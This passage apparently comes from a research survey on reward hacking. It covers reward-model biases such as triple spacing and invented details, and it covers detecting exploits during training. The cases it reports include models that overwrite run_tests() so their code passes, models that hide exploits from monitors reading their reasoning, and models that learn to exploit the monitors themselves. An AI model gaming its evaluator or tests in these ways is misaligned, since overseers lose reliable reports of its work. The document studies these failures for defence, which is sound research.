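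The average score effect and the win rate are separate averages, so a feature can count as a bias even when the reward model and the judge agree on every pair. Suppose a feature improves 40% of answers and raises their scores by 3 points, but worsens the other 60% and lowers their scores by 1 point. The average score effect is then +0.6 and the win rate is 0.4, which meets the definition of a bias.

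Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoid this problem by comparing verdicts pair by pair. Let $\Delta r_i$ be the score difference for pair $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most of the three people who judged the pair preferred the version with the feature, and 0 otherwise. The miscalibration rate is

$$\text{Miscal}(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,\mathbf{1}[\Delta r_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|,$$

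which is the share of pairs on which the evaluator and the people disagree. In the example it would be zero. But this measure ignores the size of the score difference, which affects how strongly training under a KL penalty favours the feature.

### What else a rewrite can change

In these studies, a language model writes the second version of each answer. When it adds a quotation, it may also correct the grammar or make the answer longer, and the reward model may be responding to those changes.

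Bharadwaj and colleagues separate a feature's effect on the score from the effect of rewriting by having a language model rewrite each answer twice. The model first adds the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The researchers compare the two rewrites. Suppose that rewriting adds 0.5 points and the feature adds 0.3. The first rewrite would score 0.8 points higher than the original but only 0.3 higher than the second rewrite, as long as the second rewrite adds no further polish. This method cannot separate the feature's effect from that of a change that always comes with it, such as the extra length of a quotation.

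Wang and colleagues save money by comparing the original answer with a single rewrite. This works only if the original answers rarely have the feature already. For 11 of their 17 final candidate features, at most 6% of the original answers had it, but for one, a third did. To guard against unwanted changes, they used rewriting models from three developers and asked for minimal edits that kept the length about the same. GPT-5-mini, which was also one of the three rewriters, then graded the pairs, and 95% to 99% of each rewriter's versions scored at least 9 out of 10 for changing only what was necessary.

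Even so, results can depend heavily on the rewriter. For prompts asking for TikTok video ideas, one candidate feature was long bullet points instead of short ones. It raised the score by 6.37 points with one rewriter and by 0.27 with another, so the two rewriters must have made quite different changes.

Length also remains a problem. Several of the published examples start from a one-line refusal, and an added sentence can more than triple its length. The reward model may simply score a bare refusal higher after almost any addition.

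### Letting a language model propose the features

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to find biases without deciding in advance what to look for. They chose a leading public reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, and listed 20 topics, such as opinions on political figures or requests for a workplace email. Language models then generated prompts for each topic.

The search begins with ordinary answers from six open models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, which the reward model scores. Another language model receives several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that are more common among the high-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues don't mention reward models in its instructions because they wanted to avoid a list of well-known biases. They also reverse the scores, so that the highest-scoring answers look like the worst ones, to encourage the model to name faults.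 After merging similar proposals, the search keeps up to 64 features.

A rewriter then adds each feature to answers from a small batch of prompts, and the researchers calculate the score effect and the judge's win rate. One feature beats another if it has a higher score effect and a lower win rate. For example, a feature with a score effect of 2 and a win rate of 0.4 is neither better nor worse than one with an effect of 1 and a win rate of 0.1, but both beat a feature with 0.5 and 0.45. The search first keeps the features that no other feature beats, then adds the next best group, and continues until it has 16 features.

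A language model then mutates each surviving feature by writing four variations of it. The next round tests these variations along with the survivors. After five rounds, the search has tested about 320 features for a topic and keeps at most 10.

Validation used new prompts and all three rewriters. To pass, a feature had to raise the score and have a win rate below half, with both effects statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested. Wang and colleagues then removed duplicates and features they did not consider undesirable. They tested the remaining 17 candidates, which came from 7 of the 20 topics, on a third set of prompts. An effect counted as significant in this final test only if it held up with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

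The table shows seven of the 17, with a separate figure for each rewriter:

| Feature | Topic | Score effects | Judge's win rates | Significant for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Yes |
| Quotation from a named official, without a source | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Yes |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Yes |
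| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | Yes |
| Mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behaviour | +1.87, +1.57, +0.12 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.21 | Yes |
| Ending with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | No |
| Long bullet points | TikTok ideas | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | No |

The count of ten may be slightly generous, because the two-out-of-three rule applies to the score and the judge separately. For two of the patterns, encouragement to gather evidence and mistakes that get people caught, only one rewriter's versions both clearly raised the score and put the judge off.

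The definition of bias may also be too strict, because it excludes features the judge was indifferent to, such as "Hope this helps!". That phrase earns nearly a point without improving the answer, which could put a slightly worse answer ahead of a better one.

Wang and colleagues also tested the same number of features in fewer rounds. Five rounds with four variations per feature seemed to work best and a single round worst, but they ran each version only once.

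### How the search found triple spacing

The triple-spacing bias surprised Wang and colleagues most. The search reached it from a single typo in one of the sampled answers about politics:

| Round | Feature | Score effect | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
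| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two features lowered the score, so a search for high scores alone would probably have dropped them. This search presumably kept them because the judge almost never preferred the answers that contained them. A variation on repeated words then happened to produce a feature that raised the reward model's score.

Wang and colleagues tried triple spacing on all 20 topics, and it raised the average score on 13 and lowered it on 7. The effect ranged from −3.68 for workplace emails to +2.37 for people who wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed. The mean of the 20 effects is only 0.07, so a test that mixed all the topics equally would have found almost no effect. This reward model rewards triple spacing for many conversational prompts, but not in general.

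The effect of more familiar features also depends on the topic. List formatting raised the score by 2.30 points when users asked how to do an everyday task, but by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts.

None of the sampled answers contained triple spacing, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model in training may never adopt a pattern so unlike its usual behaviour.

### Testing invented details

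The uncited quotation came from prompts about plausible events that never happened. In one pair, the original answer declines to comment on a newspaper's alleged correction, and the new version adds a denial from an editor called Jane Doe.

Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature that they wrote themselves, which was the presence of specific details about the event that are false but not obviously so. They told the rewriters not to change whether the answer refused the request. Adding such details raised the score by an average of 2.52 ± 0.51 points, which implies a 93% chance of being preferred if the score is read as a Bradley–Terry score. The judge preferred the version with the false details only 15.6% of the time.

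The clearest exploit pattern in Wang and colleagues' study is the reward model's preference for answers that give details about fictitious events, because anyone who wants accurate answers would reject those details. They speculate that such preferences help to explain why training can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate, but they did not test this by training a language model against the reward model.

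### A candidate that many people would defend

Other candidate exploits are less clearly faults. When users ask for confirmation of a conspiracy theory, the reward model favours answers that suggest speaking with a mental health professional if the topic distresses them. The suggestion is conditional, and some people find such beliefs frightening.

The final test confirmed this candidate for both the reward model and the judge. Averaged over the three rewriters, its effect on the score was 2.8 points, the largest of the 17 candidates, and the judge preferred the version without the suggestion about four times out of five.

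The result shows that the reward model and the judge disagree, but not which is right. In one example, a user insists that the rapper Tupac Shakur is alive and hiding in Cuba. Nothing in the question suggests distress, so advice about mental health could seem insulting. But the original answer is a bare refusal, and any offer of help is arguably better than that.

Wang and colleagues relied on the judge, their own check and a set of published examples rather than asking people to rate these pairs. They argue that readers can see from the examples that the new versions are worse. They also point out that the method can compare any two evaluators, even if neither is strictly better. Whether the advice is an exploit pattern therefore depends on who chooses the target. A more informative test would separate users who sound distressed from those who don't. If the reward model favoured the advice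 equally in both groups, its scores would not reflect the distress that makes the advice reasonable.

### Chosen features and human preferences

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five features in advance: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they made pairs of answers to 100 questions and collected three human judgements per pair. They then tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

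The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People usually preferred it too, and the miscalibration rate was only about 15%, but without human judgements the models' preference would have looked like a serious bias. The miscalibration rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness. The language model judges favoured excessive agreement about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models were much closer to people on this feature.

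Across all five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement may come from noise in the human votes. If the majority verdicts on a feature were random, every evaluator would have a miscalibration rate of about 50%, regardless of how it chose.

All four reward models had learned from the same public collection of comparisons, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases there. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. This is consistent with the reward models having learned their preferences from the data, but it is only a correlation, since the answers with lists may have been better in other ways. For jargon, the imbalance also seems small compared with a miscalibration rate of over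 50%.

Changing the training data gives more direct evidence of its role in these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the version with the feature was marked as worse. On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. Training data can evidently weaken these biases, but this does not prove that the original data caused them.

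In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five newer reward models, including the Skywork model that Wang and colleagues studied. They found that excessive length, flattery and overconfidence still affect these models. They also report two less familiar problems. The reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models, and the scores they give depend on the order of the answers.

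*One Bias After Another* tests reward models mainly on four sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, which lets the researchers relate each bias to task accuracy. For the simpler biases, they also try to repair the trained reward model by removing the part of its internal representation that carries the feature.

### How much the researchers have to supply

Two other methods from 2026 ask a language model to name the features, as Wang and colleagues do. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a model to explain why one answer scored higher than another. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, look for biases in language models that act as judges. All six studies use some outside information:

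| Study | What it finds unaided | What the researchers supply | How it decides that a feature is a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Features that a reward model favours | Topics and a judge | A language model's preferences and a manual check |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | How strong each chosen bias is | Five features | Human majority votes |
| Fein and colleagues | How strong each bias is | Types of bias and benchmark questions | Effects on tasks with known answers |
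| He and colleagues | Features that explain a score difference | Pairs of answers, some showing known exploits | A language model's sorting |
| Lai and colleagues | Features that mislead a judge | Seven known biases and labelled answers | More wrong verdicts |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Patterns in wording and format | Labelled data, and a classifier to test | Changed predictions when the meaning stays the same |

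RewardExplainer uses a language model, the explainer, to name features that might account for the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt. Each feature is then tested in two ways. Adding it to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. He et al. first train the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then to prefer features that pass both tests.

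Across three reward models and several versions of the explainer, the trained explainer's features passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o's own suggestions and 19% to 23% for features from a fixed list. If each edit raised or lowered the score at random, at most a quarter of features would pass both tests.

A feature can pass both tests without being a fault. For one reward model, the explainer's features included answering directly and breaking a procedure into steps, which are usually worth rewarding. He and colleagues used another language model to help pick out the suspicious features. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six, including padding, polished wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Even precise statements of uncertainty are desirable when the figures are accurate.

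The explainer's training data also included examples of known exploits, among them the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues had made. The explainer had therefore probably been trained on examples of padding before it reported finding that pattern.

He and colleagues then added the six kinds of feature to the worse answers in existing comparisons and retrained the reward models. One model's score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. But training on the same amount of ordinary comparison data raised the score to 76.2, so about 70% of the gain may have come from more training data. For the other two reward models, the share was about 60%.

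BiasScope uses a set of questions, each with a better and a worse answer. A stronger language model, the teacher, rewrites the worse answers to include a known bias, such as extra length. When the judge under test wrongly prefers one of these answers, the researchers ask it to explain its choice and then to expand on the explanation. The teacher reads these explanations and names new biases. To test a new bias, the teacher adds it to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers.

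Lai and colleagues found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges. On average, the biases raised the judges' error rate by 6.9 percentage points, from about 42.5% to 49.4%. The original labels record which answer is correct, so the method doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

The reported number of biases and their average effect are probably both too high. A bias counts as valid if it increases the error rate at all, and a feature with no real effect would do that about half the time by chance. Lai and colleagues averaged the increase over only the biases that passed this test, using the same benchmark. They report checking that neither added length nor changed answers explain the results, but those checks do not correct for this selection.

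UNMASK turns each proposed pattern into a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so anyone can check the pattern on thousands of examples and get the same result. The method first looks for patterns that correlate with a particular label and repeats the test on held-out data. It then edits texts to remove the pattern and measures how the classifier's predictions change. Of ten patterns in the sentence data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same examples. In a separate check of 100 edited texts, 94 kept their correct label.

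Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first half of the method to RewardBench 2, but did not test any reward model. In the safety section, apologetic refusals were strongly associated with the benchmark's labels, with an odds ratio of 161. This could just mean that refusing was the right response to those prompts. A reward model might still learn the pattern, but finding out whether one had would require counterfactual pairs.

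### Patterns that the search may never propose

To see what their search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases and checked whether the search's first step proposed them. They made two versions of one reward model. One added points for a chosen feature, which was an opening such as "Sure", section headings, or lists. The other stood in for the judge and subtracted the same number of points for that feature. Both versions also added random noise to the scores.

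In a test that used only the "Sure" opening, the language model could still propose the right feature when the planted effect was very small compared with the noise. But this opening is so obvious that a language model might mention it whatever the scores were, which makes the result less reassuring. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that the first step does more than pick out features that separate high scores from low ones.

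The number of sampled answers with the feature mattered more. The first step worked best when a fair number had it and a fair number did not, though the estimates are rough because each setting had only ten trials. A feature that no sampled answer has can enter the search only through mutation, as triple spacing did.

UNMASK is also limited to patterns that simple code can detect. It can count headings or words, for example, but it cannot check whether a quotation is invented. In the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, none of UNMASK's 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava cannot tell whether that part has no exploit patterns or their code could not express them.

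## Detecting exploits during and after training

Even a thorough search for exploits can miss some, so developers also need to notice when a model starts to use one. The simplest sign is a proxy score that keeps rising while an independent score stays flat or falls, as the gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

This sign comes late because both scores are averages. Suppose ordinary answers score 0.60 on the target and exploits score 0.20. If training improves the ordinary answers to 0.65 while exploits grow from nothing to 10% of all answers, the average target score still rises slightly, from 0.60 to 0.605.

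The independent score must also come from an evaluator that does not share the proxy's errors, or both scores will rise together.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a model began to exploit its evaluator, so there is no correct date against which to check a detector. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the evaluator's error themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, uses a language model to judge each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of requirements. The training reward is

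$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b.$$

Here $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the judge's ordinary score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The clean score stands in for the target, though the first judge may have its own biases.

The four planted features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a fixed layout. Wang and colleagues planted each one separately in two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions. For each combination, they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Six of the eight runs produced hacking. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and layout in the health task, and they suspect that the model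 rarely wrote such answers to begin with.

The onset of hacking is the first training step at which two signals, each averaged over five steps, both exceed their thresholds. The first signal is the average gap between the proxy score and the clean score. Since the bonus is always 0.5, this gap is half the share of answers that earn it. The second is the share of answers with a proxy score of at least 0.99 in which a simple text search finds the planted feature.

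Any threshold would be arbitrary, so Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%. They took the most common result as the onset and reported the full range. By the time the gap reached 0.08, about 16% of answers received the bonus.

The two signals are less independent than they look, because the bonus lets answers with the feature reach the top-scoring group with a clean score as low as 0.49. Both signals can appear without a fall in the clean score, so the onset marks when the model started using the feature, not when its answers got worse.

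Five of the researchers also labelled 120 answers for how visible the feature was, without knowing which training step each answer came from. On average, any two of them agreed on 85% of the labels. People can therefore recognise these features consistently, but the labelling is not an independent check of the dates.

The exploits reduced the models' ability. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, clean training (without a planted feature) raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three hacking models scored between 23.7 and 27.3. The loss was less obvious on the health benchmark, where clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4 and two of the three hacking models reached 43.2 and 44.4. A developer who compared these two only with the starting model would have seen a small improvement.

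A badly chosen second evaluator could have hidden the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the model that learned to praise itself in the instruction task scored 10.5, while the cleanly trained model scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also gives higher scores to some of the same patterns.

### Which biases a model finds and uses

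The onset varied from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues explain this by how closely each feature went with success in the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. They measure the association with an odds ratio, in which $B$ means that an answer has the feature and $T$ means that its clean score is above 0.5:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B \mid T)\big)}{P(B \mid \neg T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B \mid \neg T)\big)}.$$

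If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones have the feature, the odds ratio is 2.25. A value of 1 means no association.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
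| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |

Within each task, the model discovered features sooner when they were more strongly associated with success. The proposed explanation is that training on the task also makes these features more common, which gives the model more chances to earn the bonus. But there were only six runs, and the odds ratio does not measure how common a feature was at the start. The model could have discovered self-praise later simply because it was rarer than the other features to begin with.

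Once the model had discovered a feature, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the layout, which Wang and colleagues suspected was hard for the model to produce. They asked the untrained model for each feature directly, 300 times each. It produced the particular words every time, blessings 99% of the time and self-praise 95%, but the layout only 66%.

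A larger bonus did not make the layout spread faster. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. This may be partly because GRPO usually rescales the scores within each group of answers, so the result might not hold for algorithms that use the raw scores.

### Dating the onset from training logs

Wang and colleagues then used the six hacking runs to test a detector agent, which is a language model with tools for reading logs, running calculations and tracking hypotheses. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and proxy scores from each step, but not the clean scores or the planted feature. It typically compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and narrowed down when the change began.

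The best version of the agent missed the onset by an average of 20 steps. Most of this error came from the layout run, where the change was gradual and the agent's estimate still fell within the range. Claude Code, a general programming agent from Anthropic, missed by an average of 33 steps with the same language model, and by 45 to 70 with three of Anthropic's models. A simpler monitor read the model's reasoning at 16 fixed steps, one step at a time, and raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Reading steps separately makes it hard to notice a gradual change in style.

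All six test runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent also worked from the completed log, and the first signs of hacking are much easier to recognise in early answers when the later ones are known. A developer who wants to stop a run in time doesn't have those later answers.

### Models that overwrite their tests

CHERRL's errors are artificial, but *Steering RL Training* uses a programming mistake that a developer might really make. The environment checks solutions to LeetCode problems by calling a function named run_tests(), but a solution can define its own function with that name, which replaces the real tests. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can redefine the function.

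Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited this loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. When trained with GRPO, it learned to exploit it within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. In the final evaluation, which varied the function's name, 79% of the trained model's answers replaced the tests and passed only the replacements. Another 14% replaced the tests but also solved the problem correctly. A model trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

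Some of the replacement functions did nothing, and others printed the test values without checking them or checked only the examples given in the problem. The original tests serve as the independent score, so the researchers could label every answer. But the setting covers only one loophole and one small model.

The researchers also tested monitors that flag suspected exploits during training. With a monitor that was always right, penalising the flagged answers kept hacking at about 0%, while excluding them from training left it at 0.9%. Attempts to replace the tests kept increasing in those runs, because the monitor did not flag correct solutions that also replaced the tests.

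One monitor was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The researchers fitted the probe to distinguish exploits from other answers. It was only 80% accurate during training, yet penalising the answers it flagged reduced hacking to 0%. With a 90% accurate monitor, which the researchers made by flipping some of the correct labels, hacking averaged 15%. They suggest the probe may pick up early signs of the exploit, but each condition had only three runs, and a single hacked run accounts for the difference.

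A monitor whose verdicts affect the reward becomes part of the evaluator, so a model can learn to exploit the monitor too. Researchers have observed some examples.

### What internal representations show

The probe's success suggests that exploiting answers and normal ones have different internal representations, at least for an exploit the researchers already had examples of. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* found a similar difference in the reward model's representations.

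Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared the activations of the model that writes the answers across pairs of answers. They found that the activations were more similar when people had preferred both answers or rejected both than when they had preferred one and rejected the other, and this difference grew in the deeper layers. Answers with similar activations also tended to receive similar scores from the reward model.

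This is weaker evidence about exploits because the comparison between preferred and rejected answers does not separate out exploits. Activations that track a reward model's scores presumably also track its undeserved scores.

Huang and colleagues feed these activations into the reward model and update part of it throughout training. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of chat answers, by 5.2% to 8.0% compared with ordinary training. But in these updates, they treat the reward model's own highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the better one and its lowest-scoring answer as the worse one. If the highest-scoring answer is an exploit, the update reinforces the mistake.

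### When the change is benign

A detector that compares a model with an earlier version may react to any large change, including an improvement. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* examines this problem with a small language model that plays Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word. After each guess, green marks a letter in the right place and yellow marks a letter that belongs elsewhere. The flawed proxy gives more points for yellow than for green. The target gives points for solving the game, and more for solving it sooner.

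The study asks whether 2,000 logged games from a current model can reveal that a new model is hacking. Each game gets a weight $w_i$, which is the new model's probability of making the same guesses divided by their probability when the game was logged. The effective sample size is commonly defined as

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of games. It is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to 0 if a few games carry almost all the weight. The study treats a value below 0.05 as a sign that the logs cannot reliably evaluate the new model, and tests whether this failure could also serve as an alarm for hacking.

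| New model | Proxy score | Target score | Effective sample size | Guesses the current model would almost never choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | About the same | About the same | 0.64 | 5% |
| Benign improvement | Higher | Higher | 0.03 | 1% |
| Degraded | Lower | Lower | 0.12 | 12% |
| Three hacking models | Higher | Lower | 0.00 | 15–16% |
| Withdrawn candidate | Higher | About the same | 0.00 | 12% |

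The alarm flagged all three hacking models, but it also flagged the improved model and missed the degraded one. It measures how much the new model's play differs from the old model's, and improvement can also make that difference large.

The last column separates the benign models from the hacking ones, and the study proposes it as a possible signal. The withdrawn candidate first appeared to be a hacking model, until two repeat runs showed almost no change in its target score. But its share of unusual guesses was as high as the degraded model's, so this measure too may respond to unfamiliar play that does no harm.

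One of the hacking models solved 64.5% of games, compared with 53.0% for the model it came from, but it took longer, and its target score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. Anyone who tracked only the share of solved games would have called it an improvement, which it would be for a player who doesn't care about speed.

In a stricter test, the study compared this hacking model with a benign one that had moved about as far from the current model. A statistic counted as specific to hacking only if it tracked the gap between proxy and target clearly more closely than it tracked distance. None of the six statistics met this standard. The estimates of the gap were also unreliable because they used the same extreme weights.

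The evidence comes from single runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter model with one flawed proxy. The hacking models learned by imitating a scripted player, because seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning had failed, so hacking that emerges in training might look different. Even so, the improved model shows that a large change in behaviour is not in itself evidence of hacking, though it is a reason to run an independent evaluation.

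### An exploiting answer and an intention to exploit

A developer may have only the finished model and no useful record of how it changed during training. Whether the model's answers are exploits is a separate question from whether it intends to exploit the evaluator. An answer is an exploit because of how the evaluator ranks it against better answers, regardless of why the model wrote it. Intention here means that the model's behaviour depends on what it predicts the evaluator will reward.

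A model can exploit an evaluator without intending to. Most of the early exploits in EleutherAI's experiment, for example, looked accidental. A model can also learn a habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about rewards.

A correct answer can also be mistaken for an exploit. In the test-overwriting experiment, the 14% of answers that solved the problem and also replaced the tests were not exploits, because they would have passed the original tests anyway.

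### How early the model could have answered

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating will fail if the reasoning looks normal but the answer really comes from a loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose a method called TRACE that measures how much of the reasoning the model needed. They cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record the average proxy reward. If $R(u)$ is that average after a fraction $u$ of the reasoning, the score is the area under the curve:

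$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 R(u)\,du.$$

Suppose a model that solves a problem has a 10% chance of getting the reward until it has written 80% of its reasoning, and always gets the reward after that. Its score is 0.28. A model that copies a leaked answer might have a 90% chance from the start, for a score of 0.90. TRACE flags an answer as hacking if its score is higher than the model's average score before training.

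The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on math and programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one math version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, any negative number earned the reward. The researchers labeled answers in the first version by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed.

When the training data contained leaked answers, TRACE detected a 3-billion-parameter model's exploits much better than language-model monitors that read its reasoning. The comparison used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are exploits with the share of exploits that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. In mathematics, TRACE came close to 1, while a monitor levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

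A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss an exploit that appears only in the final answer. Some models reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the final answer, which left the monitor little to notice. TRACE caught them because they also gave negative answers when their reasoning was cut off early.

TRACE scores can also help find an unknown loophole. In a run where only about a quarter of the problems had leaked answers, Wang and colleagues split the model's answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare them. It correctly identified the problem numbers as the loophole. When they grouped the answers by the monitor's verdicts instead, the comparison did not reveal the loophole.

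TRACE assumes that exploiting the loophole takes less reasoning than doing the task. An exploit that needs a long calculation could look like honest work, although a monitor is then more likely to find it in the reasoning. Honest work on an easy problem can look like an exploit, because the model may know the answer at once and keep writing. Training could also teach a model to write more than it needs on every problem, which would raise its scores without any hacking. Models trained without loopholes kept low scores in these experiments, but Wang and colleagues recommend checking for this effect on problems known to have no loopholes.

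The threshold also works only if the starting model doesn't already cheat, since copying leaked answers would raise the baseline. The method also needs written reasoning to cut short. One small model learned to skip its reasoning altogether in a programming task, so neither TRACE nor the monitor could assess it.

A high TRACE score is evidence about how the model got its reward, but it isn't evidence about what the model intended. For example, a model can copy a number from the prompt because numbers in that position earned reward before.

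### Recognising the evaluator's gaps

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look for knowledge that would make deliberate exploitation possible. They call this knowledge proxy reward internalisation and divide it into three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the proxy will accept it, and identifying a way to exploit the difference between the two.

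Their main experiments trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. The proxy was an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a solution return an object that compares as equal to anything. A complete set of tests provided the gold score.

Two language models rated the evidence for each ability from 0 to 5, both in the reasoning that the trained model wrote during training and in its replies to direct questions about a fixed set of solutions. The replies showed more evidence, and about a third of the exploit recognition in them was missing from the written reasoning.

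The combined score is the share of known exploits for which the model's replies earn at least 4 on all three abilities. The main events occurred in this order:

| Training step (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 | Ability to judge correctness passes its threshold |
| 47 | Ability to predict the proxy's verdict passes its threshold |
| 100 | Gold score peaks at 0.49 |
| 103 | Ability to identify exploits passes its threshold |
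| 124 | Combined score passes 0.35 |
| 164 | At least a quarter of answers are exploits in two successive evaluations |

The combined score rose about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate showed. Among saved versions of the model in which fewer than 5% of answers were exploits, the exploit rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with a low combined score and 37% for those with a high one.

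But the gold score had already peaked about 24 steps before the combined score passed its threshold. A peak becomes clear only after the score has fallen for a while, so a developer with a good independent test might have had a warning at around the same time. A developer using the combined score would still need such a test, because Beigi and colleagues used the gold score to select the known exploits for the direct questions.

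A model can stop using an exploit and still recognise it. In another part of the experiment, Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was already hacking to the gold reward. Its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its combined score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training. A low exploit rate can therefore hide knowledge of exploits that the model can use again when the evaluator changes. The quick return is not surprising, however, since the model had practised these exploits before.

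The researchers also tried to read the three abilities from the model's activations just before it answered the direct questions. A simple linear measure distinguished high from low ratings with a score of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Removing these activation patterns reduced hacking by 26 percentage points and lowered general coding accuracy only from 0.61 to 0.59. It also reduced partly correct solutions that passed the proxy and increased ordinary failures, so its effect was not specific to hacking.

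The main weakness is that direct questions can prompt the recognition they are meant to measure. A programmer who reviews code for cheating would also answer them well without wanting to cheat. The study also covers only coding tasks and known loopholes, so it does not show whether the questions would warn of an exploit nobody had thought of.

### Whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader

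A more direct way to test for intention is to change what a model believes about its evaluator and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. A model may not believe what a prompt says about its grader, so they trained models on invented articles and textbooks that present the claim as fact.

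One belief is not enough. If a model learns that graders reward a certain coding style and then uses it more, it may have concluded that users like the style too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers a feature $f$ and the other authority prefers its opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

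$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite}).$$

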